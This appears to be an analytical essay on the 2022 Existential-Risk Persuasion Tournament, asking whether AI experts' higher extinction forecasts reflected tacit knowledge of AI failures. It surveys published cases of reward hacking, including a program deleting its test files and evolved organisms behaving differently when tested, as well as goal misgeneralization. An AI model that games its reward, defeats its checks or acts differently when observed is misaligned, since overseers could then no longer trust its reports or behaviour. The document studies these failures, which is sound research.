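# Were AI failures known only to practitioners? Tacit and published knowledge in the 2022 expert–forecaster disagreement on extinction risk

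## What was the disagreement, and how could knowledge of AI failures explain it?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest about threats to human survival. It brought together specialists in artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, biology and climate with "superforecasters", who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, did little to narrow the gap.

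One explanation is that AI researchers see failures at work that generalists may not read about. The systems researchers train exploit loopholes in their objectives, break when conditions change, and sometimes learn the wrong goal. A researcher who sees this every week may find it easier to believe that a far more capable system would go badly wrong than a generalist who has read only about the successes. If this explanation is right, the superforecasters reasoned well enough but lacked evidence. Whether it holds up depends a good deal on whether that evidence in 2022 was unwritten knowledge among researchers, kept inside companies, or published where anyone could have read it.

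### How the tournament worked

The contest had 169 participants, but FRI's write-ups differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Williams, in a post on the tournament's miscellaneous questions, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar, in the post on AI risk, reverses the numbers. Only Williams's version can be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

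Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its design on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). FRI looked for experts in academic labs, companies and think tanks, and research assistants screened about 500 applicants. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. An "AI expert" here is someone FRI picked for knowledge of AI, who may never have trained a model. The superforecasters had earned their name in Good Judgment Project tournaments, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost.

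Participants worked through four stages. They first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts. Next FRI merged the teams, so that AI specialists and superforecasters could read and answer each other's arguments. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Throughout, participants explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate, and the teams gathered their arguments into wikis.

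FRI paid cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most helpful by their teammates. It also set aside money to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants scored better the more closely they predicted the experts' and superforecasters' answers. An expert who knew of persuasive evidence about AI therefore had a reason to share it.

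### How far apart the groups were

The questions had strict definitions. A catastrophe meant that AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or cuts the population below 5,000. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
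| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' extinction figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The early ratios deserve little trust, because probably no one can tell one in a million from one in a hundred thousand on such a question. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a survey in which members of the public gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When FRI showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. When Karger spoke, FRI had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are probably harder to sway, but the result is still a reason not to read much into the second digit of 0.38%.

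Different views about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of the gap. The experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a closing survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that, by 2070, cheap AI could fully replace human labor or had changed the world as profoundly. Among respondents, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so a ninefold gap became sixfold. FRI also asked them to suppose that, by 2070, world output in a single year would exceed every earlier year's by more than 15%. The superforecasters again said 1%, but the experts said only 3%. At most 23 experts answered, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but some disagreement remains even when both sides assume powerful AI. That disagreement must concern what such systems would do and whether people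 could stop them, and experience of AI failures would be relevant to both questions.

The nuclear forecasts are a reason for caution about explaining the AI disagreement by knowledge of AI failures. Specialists in nuclear risk put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.07%. This sevenfold gap is nearly as wide as the one over AI, and knowledge of AI failures cannot explain it. Specialists do not give higher estimates for every risk, since experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly, at about 0.004%, on natural threats such as asteroids, where there is a long record. But something raised the nuclear experts' estimates, perhaps that people who already fear a danger choose to study it, and the same thing could have raised the AI experts' estimates too. The comparison is rough, since FRI had only ten or so nuclear experts.

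The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first, private stage to 3% by the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the superforecasters had been less worried because they lacked evidence the experts had, one would expect months of discussion to raise their estimate. Karger puts little weight on the shift, because the forecasts were not independent of one another and the news was changing at the same time. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

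Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This explanation competes with the missing-evidence account but does not rule it out. The short-run AI questions resolved so far asked about benchmark scores and other signs of progress, and a researcher could know a great deal about how AI systems misbehave and still make the same forecasts on those questions.

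### Three kinds of failure

"AI failures" covers several things, and they do not all point the same way.

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, happens when a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. A call center that pays its staff to keep calls short will find that some of them hang up on customers. They meet the target, but the target is flawed because it leaves out something the managers care about.

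*Brittleness* means that a system performs well in testing but fails after small or ordinary changes in its inputs. Similarly, a tourist who has memorized a phrasebook may be able to order dinner but get stuck when the waiter words a question differently.

*Goal misgeneralization* is the subtlest of the three. The designers reward the right behavior, and the system stays competent in new situations, but it pursues the wrong goal there. For example, a dog gets a treat for bringing in its owner's newspaper on a street where nobody else takes one. When the owner moves to a street where the neighbors also take papers, the dog brings in theirs too. It still fetches well, but it had learned to fetch any newspaper rather than just its owner's, and nobody could have seen the difference on the old street.

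### The four premises

For knowledge of such failures to explain the gap between 3% and 0.38%, four things have to be true:

1. The AI experts knew how often AI systems fail in these ways.
2. The superforecasters did not.
3. The failures are evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.
4. The evidence that the superforecasters lacked is strong enough to account for the gap.

Forecasts of AI progress give some indirect evidence that experts and superforecasters differed in knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with what happened on four tests of AI ability, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the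 experts were closer. However, predicting better how fast AI improves doesn't show that the experts also knew more about how it fails. Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions was also not correlated with estimates of long-run risk.

Readers of the results proposed a similar explanation early on. Under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a commenter asked why Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Someone replied that its members might have deeper technical expertise than the tournament's superforecasters, but called this a guess. The two groups had also answered different questions.

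Some AI failures are better evidence of extinction risk than others. A brittle system, which fails when its surroundings change, is dangerous in charge of a power grid but unlikely to outwit humanity. Someone who spends all day watching AI systems break might reasonably become less worried about extinction. Goal misgeneralization supports the fear much better, because the system stays capable while pursuing a goal nobody intended. Reward hacking falls in between, since much depends on whether developers can detect and correct it as systems improve.

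As for strength, a little arithmetic shows how much the evidence would have to do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{extinction})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no extinction})}$$

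A probability of 3% corresponds to odds of about 0.031, roughly eight times the odds for 0.38% (about 0.0038). Suppose a typical expert and a typical superforecaster would agree if not for some AI failures that only the expert knew about. To explain the whole gap, those failures would have to be about eight times as likely in a world where AI goes on to cause extinction as in one where it does not.

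The bare fact that AI systems in 2022 often cheated and broke seems unlikely to make the fraction in the formula as large as eight. New technologies usually malfunction, including the ones that turn out to be safe. If there was a one-in-two chance of seeing such failures in a world where AI never kills everyone, the fraction cannot exceed two, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would rise to at most about 0.76%. For the fraction to reach eight, the chance of seeing the failures in that world would have to be no more than about one in eight. More specific knowledge could raise the fraction further. A researcher might have learned that the usual repairs do not last, or that cheating gets harder to detect as models improve, and facts like these would be less expected in a world where AI never kills everyone.

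### Why it matters whether the knowledge was tacit

This more particular knowledge may be hard to pass on. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. People usually gain it by practice or by working alongside those who have it, and some kinds are easier to share than others. *Documented knowledge* is whatever an outsider could have read at the time in a paper, a post, a report or a public list of incidents. *Withheld knowledge* is knowledge that someone could have written down for outsiders but that nobody had published.

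If the experts' knowledge was documented, the superforecasters could have looked it up, or an expert on the same team could have shared a link and perhaps won a prize for it. If the information still never reached the superforecasters, we need to explain why four months and cash rewards were not enough. The other possibility is that they saw the evidence and were not much persuaded, in which case the disagreement is about what it shows.

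The information may well have failed to get across. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describe slow written exchanges with a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and notes that seemed hastily written. One recalls waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question. Karger, who read the exchanges during the tournament, remembers experts defending a forecast by citing the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Superforecasters answered that this was one man's opinion and not evidence. Their objection was reasonable, and examples of systems misbehaving would have given them something more substantial to respond to.

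Tacit knowledge would explain why the experts failed to persuade the superforecasters. A superforecaster could believe an expert's report that models cheat without acquiring the expert's sense of how often it happens or how persistently it recurs. This explanation fits the tournament's result, but it is much harder to test than one based on documented knowledge, which anyone can check against what was in print by October 2022 and what the teams wrote. The best available test for tacit knowledge is to see whether people who have worked closely with AI systems give higher estimates of extinction risk than people who have not.

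## What would make such knowledge tacit?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." Riding a bicycle is one of his standard examples. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers toward the side she is falling to. "The Logic of Tacit Inference" (1966) gives the rule that, for a lean of angle $a$ at speed $v$, the radius of the curve should be proportional to $v^2/a$. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and memorizing it would not keep a beginner upright.

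Recognition can be tacit too. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes medical students who learn the symptoms of diseases from a textbook but cannot use this knowledge until they have practiced at the bedside. It also cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. An AI researcher who has watched many training objectives go wrong might similarly sense that a new one will go wrong without knowing what prompted the feeling.

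Tacit knowledge can be made at least partly explicit. Polanyi notes that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that this helps in training, although the learner still has to discover how to combine them.

### Three reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Polanyi's term covers three different things. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize that the listener needs to be told. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in it. In Collins's version of Polanyi's bicycle example, staying upright takes somatic knowledge, while riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because it depends on what other road users expect.

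Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that nobody can yet foresee how to spell out the collective kind. All three look alike to a newcomer, because the way to acquire any of them is to spend time with people who have it. Someone who has read everything on a subject and still feels lost can't tell whether what they're missing is impossible to write down or nobody has written it down yet.

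Somatic knowledge, meaning physical skill, hardly matters in AI research because a computer does the training, though a practiced eye for warning signs may be partly somatic. Collective knowledge probably matters more, since researchers who work together may come to share a sense of when odd behavior is just a bug and when it is a sign of something worse. Relational knowledge could be the largest of the three, but someone could write it down for outsiders, so it is withheld knowledge, even if nobody means to hide it.

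### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied physicists trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at about atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler model could make another in a few days.

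Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports included, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or people had moved between the two. A go-between was no help unless he had built the laser himself. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

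Some of the trouble was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another scientist described giving visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people thought unimportant at the time. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both lasers worked.

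The study does not show that the knowledge was impossible to write down. Collins later judged that much of what the laser builders knew was relational, so they could have passed it on in words if they had been willing and had known what to mention. Even in 1974 he allowed that someone might one day build the laser from publications alone. He also said that the field he chose was probably unusually good for illustrating his argument, because it was new and experimental.

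A bigger problem with applying the study to forecasters is that they do not have to build anything. Most British physicists first learned that the laser worked from a short note in the magazine *New Scientist*, and they believed it enough to start building. They could not learn from print *how* to make the laser, but they could learn *that* someone had made one. A superforecaster needs the second kind of knowledge, and can learn from a paper that AI systems cheat without being able to train one.

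### When contact changes what people believe

A later study is more relevant to forecasting because it describes a case where personal contact changed what people believed as well as what they could do. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows efforts to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, with a higher Q meaning a longer ring. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside that university had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

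In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high measurement, but after a few days in Moscow the Glasgow team was convinced that the Russian results were right. Their leader told Collins that when the Russian visitor predicted that a change to the apparatus would make the reading worse, it did. The team kept believing the results through months of failure, including three weeks spent on a crystal that was worse than the Russian had told them. In June 1999, with the Russian back in Glasgow, they measured a Q of over 100 million.

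So working side by side can justify a belief that reading alone leaves in doubt. Something similar could have happened between AI researchers and superforecasters if they had shared an office. But the trust in the Russians came before the proof, and it might have lasted even if they had been wrong. Collins remarks that people would treat a similar run of failures and excuses as nearly disproving a paranormal effect. People who come to share AI researchers' fears after working with them may have learned something real, or may simply have come to trust their colleagues.

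### Learning to talk like a physicist

An outsider may be able to acquire much of a field's tacit knowledge without doing its work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this *interactional expertise*, fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practice it. People gain it by talking with practitioners for a long time. A good sports coach who has never played at a high level has it, and so do many managers of technical projects.

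Collins himself was the main test case. He spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, and found that he could join in their technical arguments. To test this, he took part in an *Imitation Game*, in which a judge sends the same questions to a member of a group and to someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell from the answers which is which. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and nine others read the answers that Collins and a real physicist gave. Seven of the nine could not tell them apart. The organizers had ruled out mathematical questions and edited out giveaways of style, so the game tested whether he could discuss the subject, not whether he could do physics. Collins describes a later, more elaborate version in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics*, and his marks in it compared well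 with those of the physicists.

Collins and Evans go further and propose that conversation alone could, in principle, make someone as fluent as a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this a bold conjecture, admit they did not really believe it at first, and say it is hard to prove or disprove. Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction useful but criticizes inconsistencies and vagueness in how they draw it. Fluency also does not guarantee good judgment. Collins once used his knowledge to challenge the physicists on a point of data analysis, and he and Evans later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

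If they are broadly right, a forecaster could learn much of what AI researchers know through reading and long conversation, without ever training a model. This might take a while, since Collins had been immersed in the field he studied for nearly a decade when he passed his first test. A forecaster would need to understand only the part of the subject that bears on the risk, which should take less time than learning to pass for a researcher. Still, four months of occasional comments from mostly anonymous teammates is a poor substitute for years of conversation.

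A clear explanation can make readers feel that they understand more than they do. Collins and Evans illustrate this with an argument Collins had with Barry Barish, who ran the gravitational-wave project LIGO. Barish said that a 40-meter prototype already had low enough noise, so a 4-kilometer detector would reach the required sensitivity through its extra length. A layperson can follow that argument and may well think it settles the matter. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same optical configuration as the one planned for the big detector. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he considered it a matter of routine engineering.

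A forecaster who has read about reward hacking might still, like a layperson, have no idea what a researcher would ask if someone claimed that developers will simply correct the objective.

### What one researcher knows

A researcher might train a simulated delivery robot by giving it a point every time a parcel crosses a doorstep. The robot could then learn to score thousands of points by sliding the same parcel back and forth over the step without ever delivering it.

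Nothing about the event is tacit, because a short description and a video would be enough for any superforecaster to understand what happened.

She also knows things she could report but usually would not. Suppose the robot cheated in 30 of 40 training runs, and her first three corrections each led to a new trick. A paper might describe the best trick and the correction that finally worked, and leave out the rest. Collins noticed the same habit in physics, where admitting how hard an experiment was can look like weakness. In the sapphire study, he proposed that scientists report how many attempts a result took. His made-up example is an experiment that first succeeded after 17 months and about 165 runs and now usually takes around seven. AI researchers could do the same for reward hacking in a sentence or two.

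Those numbers could be more useful to a forecaster than the story. A forecaster who reads an anecdote about a cheating robot can't tell from it whether robots cheat in most training runs or in one out of ten thousand, or whether the usual fixes last.

Finally, she may have a feel for which rewards an agent will exploit. When a colleague shows her a new reward, she expects trouble before she can say why. This is the best candidate for tacit knowledge in the strict sense. But even if she cannot explain her judgment, she can still tell her colleague that the reward will fail, and others can count how often she is right. They can rely on her judgment without having her skill, just as patients rely on doctors to read their X-rays.

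So tacitness alone does not explain why superforecasters would ignore her knowledge. They must also have had too little reason to trust her judgment. The Glasgow physicists had watched their visitor make predictions that came true within hours. The superforecasters could see the experts' estimates of extinction risk, but they had no such record to judge them by. A researcher's feel for rewards could also be reliable without extending to human extinction.

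### Four cases and what they predict

That leaves four possibilities. The experts' knowledge of AI failures may have been tacit, or they may have withheld it. If it was in print, the superforecasters either did not read it or read it and gave it little weight.

Each case predicts something different about who should change their minds and when. In the table, "well-read outsiders" are people who know the published work but have not trained AI systems.

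| Case | Does reading help? | Does conversation help? | Are practitioners more concerned than well-read outsiders? | Does later publication move estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit | Very little | Only if it is long and close | Yes, if their experience points toward danger | Very little, unless someone finds words for it |
| Withheld | No, because it is not in print | Yes, if practitioners are free to talk and think to mention it | Yes | Yes |
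| Published but unread | Yes | Yes, and sharing a link may be enough | No | Only if outsiders read it |
| Read but given little weight | No | Only by changing how people interpret the failures | Not because of what they know | Not if it is more of the same |

The easiest case to test is the one in which the failures were published but unread, because researchers need only give superforecasters the papers, make sure they read them, and see whether their estimates rise. If the estimates don't change, the other three cases remain possible. A few frank conversations with people inside AI companies would then help show whether knowledge was being withheld.

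Tacit knowledge is hard to distinguish from evidence that forecasters read and gave little weight. In both cases, neither reading nor short discussions change forecasters' estimates much. The clearest difference is that tacit knowledge would lead practitioners to give higher estimates than outsiders who have read the same papers.

Even this comparison can mislead, because some practitioners may have entered the field out of fear, as the nuclear experts may have entered theirs, and others out of enthusiasm. Asking the same people before and after a year of training models would be better. And if Collins and Evans are right that conversation can replace practice, people who work alongside researchers without training models should come to resemble them. Counting those people as outsiders would make tacit knowledge look less important than it is.

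The same researcher's knowledge can fall under several cases. The robot's trick may be in a paper that few superforecasters have read, the 30 runs out of 40 may be recorded in a file on her computer, and her feel for bad rewards may exist only in her head. Publishing the file might move estimates a little but leave most of the gap.

Suppose superforecasters read a new paper about AI failures in 2025 and raise their estimates. If researchers had already seen those failures by October 2022, the rise suggests that the experts had relevant evidence that superforecasters lacked. If the failures appeared only in newer and more capable systems, the experts could not have known about them in 2022 either, and the rise would be weak evidence about why the two groups disagreed.

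## Which AI failures were in print by October 2022?

By the time the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, anyone with an internet connection could read about dozens of AI systems that had exploited loopholes, broken or pursued the wrong goal. Several of the best accounts could be understood without technical training. The superforecasters had access to these accounts, though they may not have read any of them.

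The evidence in print by October 2022 varied a lot by kind of failure. Researchers had been publishing error rates for brittle systems since 2013. They had published many anecdotes about reward hacking but few measurements, and very little about goal misgeneralization.

### Stories of reward hacking

The best-known case involves the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company trained an AI agent to play it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favor the ones that earn it a higher score, or reward.

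People who play CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that an agent trying to score points would race. Instead the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

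An example with invented numbers shows why circling scored higher than finishing the race. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and a good racer hits 30 targets in a two-minute run to the finish, scoring 3,000. If a lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds, a circling boat completes 12 laps in the same time, hits 36 targets and scores 3,600. Crossing the finish line adds nothing to the score, so training does not reward the agent for doing it, and a better learning algorithm would only make the agent circle more efficiently.

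Anyone who has played a video game can follow this example. But it is one case, and Clark and Amodei do not report how many of the other racing games in their benchmark produced anything similar.

Six months earlier, Amodei and five co-authors had put reward hacking on a research agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is about accidents, meaning cases where a system built and deployed for a task its designers had in mind did something harmful and unexpected. It drew on 170 papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). Much of the discussion is about an imaginary cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. A general reader could follow most of the paper, but would learn more about the failures researchers feared than about any they had observed.

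The richest set of real cases came from digital evolution, a neighboring field in which a computer makes many copies of a program or simulated creature with small random changes, keeps the ones that score best on some measure, and repeats the process. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for their stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. In one from the 1990s, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to learn to walk and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high average speed. Another team used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers it returned were in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing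 out of order. A third experiment compared each program's output with the right answers stored in a set of files, until one program deleted the files and the test gave every program a perfect score.

In the anecdote closest to the fears about advanced AI, a researcher named Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to climb again. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying when they met them, so they passed the test and then copied faster back in the main population. Ofria changed the test inputs to match normal conditions, but the organisms then evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved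 the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line. Selection alone had made tiny programs with no understanding of anything behave differently when tested.

Before 2018, Lehman and colleagues write, researchers mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth, in lab meetings or as comic relief in talks. A bug that ruins an experiment does not fit a scientific paper, so people fixed it and moved on. In Collins's terms this was relational tacit knowledge, which people could have stated but hadn't. The collection documented only some of it, and the organizers describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. They also write that selecting for something other than what you meant to select for is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. Practitioners had therefore published a judgment about frequency in plain English, though without a number.

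Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, had been keeping a public list of such cases across AI. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the total at around 60. In one case, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This case is more troubling than the Lego one because human judgment was supposed to be the remedy for badly written rewards.

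Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviors common and expect the problem to get harder as systems become more capable. *Specification gaming* was written for machine-learning researchers, according to a reply to a reader's feedback under the copy on the forum LessWrong. But the post includes short video clips, and a reader without technical training can see that the block is upside down.

By 2022, researchers treated these failures as common knowledge. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from that year, opens by calling it "well known" that pursuing a stand-in for the real goal can lead to unintended outcomes. Its first example is the boat.

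### Measurements of reward hacking

Sixty examples show that reward hacking happens, but not what makes it better or worse. In January 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that nobody had yet studied this systematically, and they tested whether more capable agents hack their rewards more.

They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks, trained agents on them, and graded the agents on a separate "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

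The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The true goal included short journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there, which can raise the average speed. Suppose merging slows all ten cars to 50 miles an hour, so the average is 50. If nine cars travel at 60 while the tenth stays on the ramp, the average is 54, even though the tenth car never finishes its journey.

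For five of the nine flawed rewards, larger agents did worse on the true goal. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, with little warning in the results from smaller agents. Hacking appeared even where the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's. Each of the three detectors they report results for scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score 50%.

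For someone worried about extinction, this was probably the most important paper on reward hacking available during most of the tournament, because its results suggest that the problem can grow as AI improves. It has two weaknesses as evidence. Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed rewards themselves to see what would happen, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often a designer who is trying to get the reward right will fail. And some of the hacking looks mild. In the pandemic simulation, the larger agent brought in restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which a superforecaster could reasonably have called good policy. It counts as a failure only because the true reward included the political cost of acting before the public could see the danger.

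The agents in that study acted in simulations. Language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, usually learn from human feedback instead. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 case where a system trained too hard to maximize its reward model's score wrote summaries that people judged to be worse.

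Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They describe it as "frequently observed, but not carefully measured", because collecting enough human judgments is expensive. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

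At first both scores rose. After a point, the small model's score kept climbing while the gold score fell. The simplest way to produce this is best-of-$n$ sampling, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the small reward model likes best. For that method, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the language model would normally give. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly the small model's mistakes offset this benefit. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the improvement is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than with no optimization. For reinforcement learning,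 the curve has the same general shape, but $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

These results could have moved a careful forecaster in either direction. They suggest that optimizing hard enough against an imperfect reward model eventually does harm. But the harm was predictable, and it shrank as the reward model got bigger or saw more data. The larger language model also did not over-optimize more than the smaller one, which is more reassuring than the highway result, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that the pattern may not hold for systems that can.

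The paper appeared on 19 October, twelve days before the tournament closed, and is hard to follow for anyone outside the field. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes it as the closest experimental forerunner of its own work, so forecasters had little else of the kind to find. Two of its footnotes also hint at how much had stayed inside OpenAI. In one, Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their trained models had given very long answers when a short one would have been better. In the other, they say that one of their results contradicts "some other internal findings", but they do not elaborate.

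### Goal misgeneralization

The first experiments on goal misgeneralization came out in May 2021. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

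The reward was correct, and the agent received it only for collecting coins. But on the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior and so received the same reward, and "go right" was probably easier to learn. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't heading for the wall itself. Yet the part of the system that estimates how promising a position is gave its highest ratings to spots just before the wall. The part that rates positions and the part that chooses moves had learned different wrong lessons from the same correct reward.

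Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned points only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them, including many it could never use.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. A skeptic could fairly call this an easy solution, but it depended on the researchers already knowing that the coin's position was what mattered. A designer who has not noticed that a feature of the training levels never varies will not think to vary it.

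A forecaster looking for this failure in 2021 would have had trouble finding it, because the first version of the paper called it "objective robustness failure". The researchers later took the name "goal misgeneralization" from a forthcoming DeepMind paper. That paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), came out in early October 2022, less than four weeks before the tournament ended.

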